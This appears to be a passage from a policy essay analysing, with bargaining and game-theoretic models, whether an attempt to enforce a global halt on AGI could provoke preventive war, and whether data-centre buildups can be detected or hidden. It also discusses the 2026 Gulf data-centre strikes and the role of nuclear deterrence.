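Fearon models two states that divide a benefit every year while one of them grows stronger. Each year the growing state demands a share, and the other either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole benefit from then on. Fearon assumes that each state acts as a single rational decision maker, hides nothing and never changes its aims. Under these assumptions, the commitment problem alone is enough to cause a war.

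Suppose the growing state is the enforcing power. The benefit is 1 a year, and each future year counts for 0.9 of the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. The rival would have a 0.4 chance of winning a war today, and fighting would cost it 2, once. For the rival, war now is worth

0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2

Now suppose the buildup will cut the rival's chance of winning to 0.05 by next year. War would then be worth less than nothing to the rival, so it would have to accept any terms, and the enforcing power would have no reason to leave it anything. The most the enforcing power can offer to keep the peace is all of this year's benefit, which is worth 1. Attacking this year is worth more than that to the rival, so it attacks.

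If the rival's chance of winning falls only to 0.35, war next year would still be worth 1.5 to it, so the enforcing power would have to leave it that much. Discounted to today, that is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. With this year's benefit of 1, peace can be worth 2.35 to the rival, so it does not attack.

The rival's losses from fighting matter as much as the shift in power. If those losses would be 4, attacking today is worth nothing, and the rival stays at peace even though it will have almost no bargaining power next year.

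| Rival's chance of winning next year | Cost of war to the rival | Value of war now | Most that peace can be worth | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 35% | 2 | 2 | 2.35 | No |
| 5% | 4 | 0 | 1 | No |

When the loss from war is 2, a rival will attack if it expects its chance to fall from 40% to below about 31%.

Fearon's general condition for an attack is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

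Here p₁ and p₂ are the growing state's chances of winning now and next year, δ is the weight on next year (0.9 in the example), and c is the other state's loss from war. The formula works only while the declining state can still get something for not fighting. At a 5% chance it can't, so those rows require comparing the payoffs directly.

The enforcing power never attacks anyone in this example. Fearon stresses that a declining state goes to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily because it expects an invasion. He points out that if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not then have invaded the United States. The Americans fought to stop Iraq from gaining so much control over oil that it could dictate terms. So China would still have its motive for war even if the American government sincerely had no plans to attack it.

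A promise of even a small share would be enough if the rival believed it. If the enforcing power could guarantee the rival a little over 11% of the benefit in every later year, peace would be worth more than 2 and the rival would not attack. But if the enforcing power promised 30% and the rival thought it had only a one-in-three chance of keeping its word, peace would be worth 1.9 and the rival would still attack.

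Fearon notes that the rival also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, it would keep its bargaining power and would not need to fight now. But few would believe that threat from a state with a 5% chance of winning. A state might try to make the threat believable by handing retaliation to a machine, but that would carry the dangers of the Soviet "dead hand".

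These numbers assume, as Fearon's model does, that the growing state sets the terms. Powell asks how much the growing state could credibly leave to the other side, counting what it would save by not fighting. Suppose war next year would cost the enforcing power 2 as well. It could then expect 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 from fighting, so it could credibly leave the rival up to 2.5. Peace could be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25 to the rival, and a fair share of that would be enough to prevent an attack.

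An enforcing power that can withstand retaliation would lose almost nothing in a war, so it would leave the rival 0.5 at most. Peace would then be worth no more than 1.45 to the rival, and no amount of bargaining would prevent the attack. The shield against retaliation may therefore give the rival more reason than any other part of the capability to attack before the shield is ready.

### Two effects of speed

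Powell shows that war follows when power shifts by more in a single period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In one version of his model, with states that care a great deal about the future, the declining state attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the fall in the rival's chance of winning, and d is the fraction of the benefit that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefit, attacking first is rational only if the rival's chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no fall is large enough to make attacking first rational.

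A faster buildup gives the rival a stronger motive to attack, even when the total shift in power is the same. Suppose the earlier rival's chance of winning still falls from 40% to 5%, but over seven years, at 5 points a year. In the first year, war is worth 2 and peace can be worth 2.35. In the second, war is worth 1.5 and peace can be worth 1.9. By the time the rival's chance has fallen to 20%, war is worth nothing. The rival ends up as weak as in the earlier case, but attacking is never the better choice.

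A faster buildup also gives the rival less time to notice what is happening, agree on a response and get its forces ready to attack. If an attack next year looks hopeless, attacking today is better than giving in only when the chance of success is above 30%. A rushed attack with a 25% chance would be worth 0.5, while giving in would be worth up to 1. So a buildup that takes three months might be safer for the enforcing power than one that takes two years, even though the shorter one is more frightening.

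But a rival that expects a sudden buildup can prepare for it. It might break into American power companies' networks years early and keep that access, or maintain plans to strike particular data centres. Moving quickly would then give the enforcing power little protection, and the rival would have just as much reason to attack. If American intelligence discovered the preparations, the United States would want to finish even sooner. Mazarr identified the same incentive to hurry in threats of sabotage.

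*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) finds that relatively slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause war, and that it may come only after a delay. A state with more to lose is more willing to fight over a small decline. Assuming the same losses from fighting as before, a state with an 80% chance of winning today would attack if it expected that chance to fall by 5 percentage points by next year, but a state with a 40% chance would not attack over the same drop.

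A delay is especially plausible with AI, because progress could be steady for a while and then speed up. Suppose the rival expects its chance of winning to fall from 40% to 38% in the first year and then to 5% in the second. It does better to wait until the end of the first year to attack, just before the large drop. If the first year passes without an attack, the enforcing power might wrongly conclude that its rival has accepted the buildup.

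### Striking first and giving way in steps

The rival's attack in these examples is preventive. A preemptive attack, by contrast, becomes tempting when striking first helps a state win. Fearon compares that situation to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone.

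Suppose two rivals want a prize worth 1. Whoever strikes first has a 75% chance of winning it, and each side loses 0.2 if they fight. Striking first therefore has an expected value of 0.55, so each side needs at least that much not to attack. Two shares of 0.55 add up to more than the whole prize, so no peaceful division is stable.

Fearon doubts that an advantage this large often causes war by itself. In July 1914, even leaders who believed strongly in attacking first did not argue that war was unavoidable whatever the diplomats agreed, and they had previously been at peace while holding the same weapons. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle, because they leave fewer deals that both sides would keep. He considers preventive motives more common, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began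 as a preventive war.

Powell explains both kinds of attack by a sudden shift in power. A state that negotiates when it could strike causes such a shift, because it gives its opponent the chance to strike first. This could be a serious problem for cyberattacks on data centres. The next software update may close a secret way into a network, so each day of talks risks losing it.

A rival might also be able to give way gradually. Powell describes a later paper by Fearon that models two states bargaining over something that itself produces military power, such as territory. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the weaker state in this model never fights early, even though each concession leaves it less able to resist the next demand. The stronger state always asks for just as much as the weaker one will give up without a fight.

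An enforcing power might use this approach by demanding that China close one large data centre and later another. Powell shows that it can fail if a small concession produces a jump in the other side's power, as when a state gives up a mountain pass. Handing over a list of every hidden data centre might have that effect, since the enforcing power could then destroy them all in one attack. China might therefore close some sites peacefully but fight rather than hand over the list.

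### A buildup that the rival can't confirm

Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war assume that power shifts for reasons outside the two states' control, as when one economy outgrows the other. But a government chooses whether to build the capability to enforce a halt. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro study shifts that a state chooses to bring about, because they think military investment produces most large and rapid shifts in power.

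They find that peace prevails if the decision to invest is perfectly visible, because the other side's threat of preventive war deters the buildup. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may hope to finish it before its opponent finds out. The opponent knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that a buildup is under way.

Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that the enforcing power has a secret project that will cut the rival's chance of winning a war to 5%. If the project exists, peace is worth at most 1 to the rival. If it doesn't, the balance stays as it is and peace can be worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The average is 1.9, less than the 2 the rival can get from war, so it attacks even though there may be no project.

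An open bid avoids wars of that kind, but it also gives the rival a definite target to threaten. If the rival's threat to attack is credible, Debs and Monteiro's result implies that the United States would abandon the bid, and there would be no halt. If war would harm the rival too much for the threat to be credible, as in the last row of the table above, the bid goes ahead. Neither case ends in war, but the United States gets its enforcement capability only in the second. Supporters of an open bid therefore need a rival that can see the buildup but would lose too much by going to war to stop it.

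Two features of AI make this result less reassuring. American companies build data centres to make money, so a Chinese threat aimed at the US government might not deter them. The government could then take over a large industry quite late, and Chinese intelligence might miss that decision even if it had seen every data centre. The threat also works only on a government that would rather go without the capability than fight a war. A president who believed that uncontrolled AI would otherwise kill everyone might accept the war.

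Uncertainty can also calm a rival. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the assumption that states know how power will shift. In its model, states estimate future changes from their own and their opponents' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than in the standard models. A Chinese government that judged American AI by its past rate of progress might therefore stay calm for much of the window, though partly because it failed to foresee a sudden acceleration. An open bid would make that calm less likely, since the United States would be announcing a break with the trend.

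### When an attack over AI is likeliest

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this kind of theory to AGI. It examines three scenarios in which the pressure to attack could lead to war, assuming that rapid progress towards AGI continues. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, names four variables that determine the danger (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 430*). Each variable corresponds to something in the worked example.

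| Variable | In the example | Likely effect of an open bid for enforcement capability |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | The fall from 40% to 5% | A large shift looks more likely |
| How well an attack would work | The 40% chance of winning today | Falls if the enforcing power hardens and disperses its data centres |
| What an attack would cost | The 2 subtracted from the value of war | Rises if the enforcing power credibly threatens heavy retaliation |
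| How inevitable conflict or coercion seems | The terms the rival expects from next year on | Coercion looks certain, because the enforcing power has announced its first demand |

Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is more likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The risk rises further if leaders also believe that these changes will come quickly and that the first country to benefit will keep its advantage. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind may think it has time to catch up.

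Leaders would also have to believe that force could stop the shift without starting a general war that left them just as badly off. It would be hard to convince them of all this, and Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They recommend, among other things, making attacks harder by spreading AI development across many protected data centres instead of a few vulnerable ones. In the example, cutting the rival's chance of success today from 40% to 30% would remove its motive to attack.

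They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The bargaining model may explain why. A state with a monopoly has more to lose from a given decline, like the state with an 80% chance of winning that fights over a loss of 5 points. A state that is behind has less to defend and may still hope to catch up.

This finding makes a preventive attack by the rival look less likely than much of the debate suggests. But it also counts against enforcement, because a power that stops everyone else from building AGI is preserving a monopoly. That power might start the war itself if it discovered a Chinese project that was about to succeed and had not yet finished its defences against retaliation.

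Clark points out that when advisers convince leaders of how powerful AI may become, those leaders become more likely to consider an attack, even though informing them seems obviously right. An American government that wanted the capability to enforce a halt would have to persuade voters and Congress that it was worth its enormous cost, and in doing so would make the same case to Beijing.

### Root's games

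Full-scale war is the form of attack that harms the attacker most, so a rival that would lose too much from war might still find sabotage worthwhile. Suppose delaying the buildup by a year would let the rival keep half of next year's benefit, which is worth 0.45 today. An operation with an even chance of success would then be worth attempting if the rival's expected losses from it, including from any retaliation, were less than about 0.22.

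Root models the race to AGI between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, which is played once, economic growth is highest if the two countries cooperate, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and in equilibrium both adopt a policy of sabotage. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose both countries grow by 4% if neither sabotages the other and by 2% if both do. If only one does, it grows by 5% and its victim by 1%. Whatever its rival does, each country grows one percentage point faster if it sabotages, so both do, and each grows by 2% instead of 4%.

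Root next adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that might follow from a breakthrough in AGI. These give each country a stronger reason to compete, because a country that falls behind could now face a weapon it can't counter, in addition to having a smaller economy.

Repeating the game normally makes cooperation easier, though Root finds that it also makes the competition worse. With the growth rates above and future years discounted as before, permanent cooperation is worth 40, while cheating once and facing mutual sabotage ever after is worth 5 + 18 = 23, so a patient country would cooperate. But repetition might not help if one side can win outright, because cooperation depends on being able to punish a cheater next time, and a country that has lost everything, like the loser among Fearon's gunslingers, gets no next time. If cheating once secured a wonder weapon worth 10 in every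 later year, cheating would be worth 95, more than cooperating.

The possibility of preemptive strikes further increases the instability. The two countries have room to cooperate against the spread of AGI only in the last game, which also includes the dangers they share.

Root assumes only two players, so the games leave out Russia and any company that acts against its government's wishes. The order of the results is still informative because, in the games, anything that makes AGI look more useful as a weapon makes the two countries more inclined to attack, and only a shared danger makes them less so. A government seeking support for an enforcement capability would probably need to emphasise both AGI's usefulness as a weapon and the shared danger.

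### When holding back is in each side's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad the shared danger must be before two rival states would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. An earlier RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, combined the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma in one model of the race that includes states' beliefs about costs and timelines. Roussel and colleagues specifically model the choice of a moratorium, and they allow the harm from losing control of AI to exceed the benefit of winning.

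Each state either races or pauses. A racing state that builds superintelligence first has a 15% chance of losing control of it, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state takes no such risk but moves more slowly. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if the winner takes all (W = 1). Both states lose C in a disaster. The variable σ measures how uncertain they are about what it takes to build superintelligence.

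For two equally capable states, let B = 0.15/σ, which measures how much racing helps against a rival that has paused. A state will pause in response to a pause if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))/0.3 − 1

It will pause even if its rival races if

C ≥ 0.85W(e^B − 1)/0.3 − 1

These formulas give the following ranges for C:

| Setting | Both race | Both may pause, if they trust each other | Both pause, whatever the other does |
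|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), little uncertainty | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues call these three outcomes "Preemption", "Trust" and "Safe Harmony". Neither state can attack the other in their model, so "Preemption" here means racing to get ahead. The middle column shows the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described.

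An open bid for enforcement capability would probably increase the winner's advantage, because the loser of the race would then have to submit to the winner's enforcement. Suppose both governments put the harm from a disaster at 1.2. With a winner's advantage of 0.7, they could agree to pause if they trusted each other. If the bid raised that advantage to 1, both would race however much they trusted each other.

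A fourth outcome, "Subversion", appears when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states paused. If the harm from a disaster is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, which raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. This is a real danger for plans to build a lead and then use it for safety, as Aschenbrenner proposed. If the harm is above 3.6, though, both states pause, and the leader doesn't have to force the follower to stop.

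The model leaves out a good deal. In it, the states choose only once and know how far apart they are, and the race ends when one of them builds superintelligence. A state that pauses can still win, so the pause is closer to slow and careful development than to a decades-long halt. Citing expert warnings, polls and government summits, Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly expect a loss of control to be very harmful, but they accept that competition still dominates.

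Suppose that, in this model, China counts a disaster as a loss of 8 and expects the United States to race and win. The 15% risk of disaster alone is then an expected loss of 1.2, which is more than a safe victory would be worth. That fear would make China more willing to join a mutual pause. If the model also allowed attacks, the same fear would give China a reason to attack an American project that refused to pause, even if China believed every American promise about what would happen afterwards.

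## Whether the buildup can be seen, hidden or stopped

Before attacking an American AI project, China would want to know how far along it was and how quickly the Americans could repair it. The United States would need similar knowledge about China to enforce a halt, because it can't shut down data centres it hasn't found.

### What shows from outside

A large data centre is easy to spot. Nearly all the electricity its chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is the best outward sign of what the building is for. *How to Catch a GPU* works out how this sign weakens as sites get smaller.

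| Size (H100 chips or equivalent) | Power draw | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites seem to detect data centres reliably down to about 10 megawatts. A recognition program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built found every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. This was one small test, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

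Most other methods need some help from the country being observed. Aircraft take sharper pictures, but a state can keep them out of its airspace. Electricity records would show which buildings draw the same power day and night, but the utility would have to hand over the records. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power.

Chip purchases can also reveal a buildup. Scher and colleagues point out that even classified government programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings that house only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. About 1.1 million of the untraced chips are in China. Many may well be in ordinary commercial data centres,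 but they could fill eleven clusters of 100,000 chips, so ownership records can't rule out a secret project.

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could be sure of finding a site that a state deliberately hid, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Running for 100 days at 30% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4. At the same rate over the same period, 100,000 H100s could do about half as many operations as xAI used for Grok 4, the largest training run when Epoch AI wrote *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. A hidden site could therefore probably match the training runs of a few years ago, and better algorithms would get more out of the same chips.

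Mines and ordinary industrial buildings are more practical places to hide a data center than the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* finds that a cluster of 100,000 H100s could in principle train a model underwater, but that technicians would struggle to maintain it. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* At that rate, 100,000 chips would have nearly 50 failures a day.

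The buildup will also get easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before, so in five years the same computing power will need only a tenth of the electricity. It describes spies, leaks and whistleblowers as a highly feasible way to look for secret projects. They may remain the best source when a project can't be detected from its buildings.

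### The observability argument

Even a perfect photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering questions for the public. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites the International Energy Agency's finding that AI's energy use has shifted decisively from training to running finished models, although other researchers think the trend is unclear. So a rival that sees a huge new American data centre learns little about how close the United States is to superintelligence.

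Threats of sabotage, such as those in MAIM, require each side to know roughly how far the other has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither side can know this well enough. Compute, chips and data centres are visible, but progress also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and ways to learn from less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials from the Biden and Trump administrations with its R1 model in January 2025, even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

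Monitoring is harder still because a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before foreign analysts understood what had happened. Analysts would also have to follow many laboratories at once, including at least a dozen in the United States, some of which spread their work over several sites. Spies who can measure a laboratory's progress can also steal its ideas, so its government can't tell whether a foreign agent wants only to check the laboratory's progress or to copy its work.

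A state could miss a breakthrough until it is too late, or mistakenly attack a harmless project. AI Frontiers gives an example in which China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service, and Washington mistakes the purchases for a dash to superintelligence and orders sabotage.

False alarms would be a particular problem for a power trying to enforce a halt, because it would have to search so many harmless buildings. Suppose 5,000 buildings in a country could house a small cluster and 20 of them do. If American intelligence recognises 90% of the real ones and wrongly suspects 1% of the others, it will identify 18 clusters and about 50 harmless buildings. Striking all 68 would still leave two clusters intact.

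China can probably see an American bid for enforcement capability more clearly than the United States can see the projects it wants to stop. AI Frontiers describes security at Western laboratories as shockingly lax and Chinese laboratories as much harder to infiltrate, though Chinese companies reveal much by publishing their models. If the United States locked down its laboratories to protect its lead, China would still see the construction sites but would have to guess about the models. Debs and Monteiro's work suggests that such uncertainty can lead a state to attack a project that doesn't exist.

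A commentary in AI Frontiers recommends tracking more indicators (including algorithms, talent and energy), setting clear thresholds for action, and continuing to discuss how deterrence should work. Tracking energy and talent seems practical. Algorithms are harder to track because a foreign government would need informers inside the laboratories, and the commentary warns that more espionage could increase tension.

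### Spreading a project out

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways to train a model in more than one place. A large company can link its own data centres, or many small owners can pool their chips over the internet. In both cases, each site usually works on its own share of the training data, and the sites regularly combine their updates to the model. The more often they do this, the faster their connections have to be.

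Epoch AI modelled a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre-optic cable. The run would use about 100 times as much computation as Grok 4. Spreading it out would add at most five days to a 100-day run and less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. The run is hypothetical, but Google has already split training between neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia has tested it between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

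Every site in that design would draw at least 300 megawatts, so satellites would find them all. But an attacker would have many more sites to hit. If five of 23 equal sites were disabled throughout, the run would take about 128 days instead of 100, provided the others could stay connected.

Training over the ordinary internet is harder to see and much less advanced. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest models trained this way used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. Compute for these projects was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold at the frontier. Epoch AI still doubted that they would catch up this decade, mainly because small companies and volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. That limit would hold back a government much less, because it might already own the chips or be able to seize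 them.

A state, too, would waste computation if it spread a training run across sites. Moving from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computation, and Epoch AI suggests that a run over 10,000 sites might need six times as much as a centralised one.

Rahman estimates the hardware cost of training a model across clusters too small to require registration under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Exceeding the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would cost about $1.6 million. Reaching 10²⁵, a threshold in the European Union's AI Act, would cost $31 million, and reaching 10²⁶, a threshold in California law, would cost $3.8 billion. The 10²⁶ run would be 100 times larger than the 10²⁴ run but cost more than 2,000 times as much. It would also be so inefficient that the model would be only about as good as one trained in a single place with GPT-4's compute.

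The higher figures are uncertain because the largest real run of this kind that Rahman mentions, Covenant-72B, used less than 0.5% of the computation that the $3.8 billion run would. So a rich state could probably spread a GPT-4-class project across sites too small for satellites to find, but nobody has shown that it could do the same at today's frontier. A state hiding only from satellites could also use bigger clusters than the treaty allows, which would waste less.

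AI research may be easier to spread out than training. Much of it could be done by many copies of a finished model, writing code and analysing results without needing constant contact with one another. Epoch AI describes how the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate practice answers for a model called INTELLECT-2. Some experiments would still need large clusters. But if Hendrycks and Khoja's red line is fully autonomous AI research, a state might cross it without building anything that would stand out in satellite images.

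Rahman thinks chip registers, limits on unregistered clusters, inspections and rewards for whistleblowers could together make scattered training detectable again, but that monitoring internet traffic probably wouldn't work. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses lowering the size at which clusters need monitoring, which would make tracking more difficult and intrusive, and suggests that intelligence agencies could search for hidden operations directly. A country enforcing a halt alone would have to rely mostly on its spies inside China.

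### What the attacks in the Gulf did

Until 2026, nobody knew from experience what a military attack on a large commercial data centre would achieve. On 1 March that year, Iran responded to an American military operation by launching drones that damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Fortune (2026) reported that drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly and that one landing nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from fire suppression caused more damage.

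Iran fired missiles at an Amazon site in Bahrain again in July, saying the company provided cloud services for American military intelligence. The United States attacked an Iranian data centre. By early August, the two countries had attacked at least five data centres in the region, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026).

Recovery has been slow. In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of the three separate parts, or zones, of its UAE cloud network. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, and it gave no date for restoring service (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). But most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

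An attack can thus close a building for more than half a year without stopping the work done there for that long. The Gulf attacks are an imperfect guide to an AI race, because they hit cloud data centres in a war zone, at least one of them twice. Repairs might go faster in peacetime, but a frontier training cluster could be harder to replace than ordinary cloud servers if the necessary chips were scarce.

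A project that loses a fraction f of its compute for r months loses about f × r months of work, which gives a simple estimate of how much of the project an attacker would have to disable.

| Share of compute lost | Length of the outage | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| One of 23 equal sites | 12 months | Two weeks |
| A quarter | 8 months | Two months |
| Half | 12 months | Six months |
| All | 6 months | Six months |

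Delaney forecasts Chinese sabotage that delays the project by six months. To cause that delay, China would have to disable half of the project's compute for a year, and even that might not be enough if the American government could take over other companies' data centres. An attack that large on American soil would be an act of war.

There is less evidence on cyber sabotage. Hackers might delete a model or quietly corrupt its training. If the developers had a clean copy, they would lose the work done since they made it, plus the time needed to find the fault and secure their systems. For example, six weeks of unnoticed corruption and two weeks of repairs would set them back about two months. Physical damage to machinery could take longer to fix. Hackers could try again, but the developers would know more about what to look for. One successful operation therefore seems more likely to delay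 developers by weeks or months than by years, though this is a guess based on how developers recover.

To maintain a halt for ten years, an enforcing power would have to succeed repeatedly against a rival that learned from each attack.

The Gulf attacks also weaken one of Delaney's reasons for doubting that China would strike, that states don't attack one another's civilian data centres. Iran and the United States have now both attacked data centres. But they were already at war, and Iran hit American companies' sites in neighbouring countries, not in the United States. An unprovoked Chinese strike on data centres in Virginia or Texas would still be far more radical.

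### Hardening and its side effects

An insurance executive told CNN that builders can't do much to protect a data centre from bombs and drones, since it is essentially a giant warehouse full of expensive equipment. Companies rely instead on spare capacity elsewhere. Brookings says reinforced buildings, underground sites, jamming and air defences could offer protection, but warns that they are costly and may fail against repeated attacks by cheap drones or disruption of the power supply.

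The UAE is considering most of these measures anyway. It had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi, one of the largest outside the United States. *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, 2026) cites anonymous sources who say that after the attacks officials began to favour a network of data centres spread over the country, with air defences and some underground construction. *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (财联社, 2026) reports that the first phase would still go ahead, with changes to help it withstand air attacks, and that the most sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, might go inside mountains.

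The UAE has an obvious reason to fortify its data centres that is unrelated to racing to superintelligence. Other governments with valuable data centres now have the same reason, so fortification is a weaker warning sign than Hendrycks and Khoja hoped. China, for example, might put a large cluster inside a mountain only to protect it from drones.

### Whom concealment helps

Concealment helps a rival more than it helps an enforcing power, because one surviving project can defeat a halt. If China has ten hidden sites and the United States has a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance that it finds them all is only about 35%. Hiding the sites would slow China's training and complicate maintenance. They might fall too far behind to win a race, but they could still build the kind of dangerous AI that the halt is supposed to prevent.

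Hiding chips also makes restraint hard to prove. If China stopped frontier training but kept its chips in secret buildings to protect them, the United States would know that chips were missing but not why, and might search more aggressively or attack.

The United States could conceal the most alarming part of its buildup, since its rivals can't photograph a model's abilities. Concealment might give them less time to respond, but it would also weaken any deterrent effect of the American lead. If Washington announced what its models could do to frighten Beijing, Beijing would have reason to suspect exaggeration. AI Frontiers predicts that states under threat of sabotage will understate their progress, so Beijing couldn't take modest American claims at face value either.

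A demonstration would be more convincing than an announcement, but if the United States switched off a secret Chinese data centre to prove that it could, that would itself be an attack.

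## Whether nuclear weapons limit what AI enforcement can achieve

An attack on China's data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads and is producing more. To force a halt on China, the United States would first have to destroy those weapons, block them, or be confident that China wouldn't use them to protect its AI projects.

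Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. If AGI threatens deterrence, they argue, states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, which will endanger everyone no matter who wins.

### Fearon's argument

Fearon, whose bargaining model explains when a declining state attacks, expects nuclear deterrence to survive advances in AI. His 2025 chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues starts from the fact that a nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, but the United States can't safely invade it and has failed to make it give up its nuclear programme.

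Fearon compares a conflict between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more.

To escape the auction, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts that it could rely on either.

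A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same time, and thousands of steps would have to go right. Nobody can rehearse such a strike on the real target, whereas the operators of an air traffic system, which is also very complex, run it every day and learn from its faults. AGI might therefore produce a better plan without being able to estimate reliably how likely it was to work.

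Even without AGI, the defender can make itself harder to disarm. It can build decoys, or choose routes by tossing a coin, which no computer could predict without information it can't get. It could keep missile submarines in a large lake such as Baikal, where the ships that hunt them can't go. Hackers might disable a command system, but probably only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. The defender can also cut its command systems off from outside networks and authenticate orders with printed codes.

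Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a state could smuggle small nuclear devices the same way. It could also release underwater drones near a port.

He makes an exception for an AGI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, although there might then be greater worries than nuclear weapons. He also accepts that AGI could reduce the damage an attacker should expect from retaliation, at least until the attacker's rival adapted.

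Fearon mainly discusses conquest, but he thinks nuclear weapons also protect a state against coercion over anything it cares about enough. Whether that includes a halt depends on how China sees it. China probably wouldn't risk losing Shanghai over one data centre, so the United States might get away with limited sabotage. In Fearon's auction, Chinese leaders would bid much higher if they thought a halt would make their country permanently subordinate. An American government that thought uncontrolled AI would kill everyone would bid just as high, and the auction is most dangerous when both sides care that much.

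### How AI might find and destroy the weapons

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have long argued that nuclear arsenals are becoming easier to destroy. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985, and that better guidance had since raised the chance to about 90%. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), Press adds that greater accuracy lets an attacker aim three or more warheads at one silo. Attackers could previously use at most two, because the first explosions might wreck the warheads that followed.

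For a rival with 200 silos, the extra warheads make a great difference. The figures below assume that each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

| Warheads aimed at each silo | Silos likely to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Almost zero |
| 2 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 82% |

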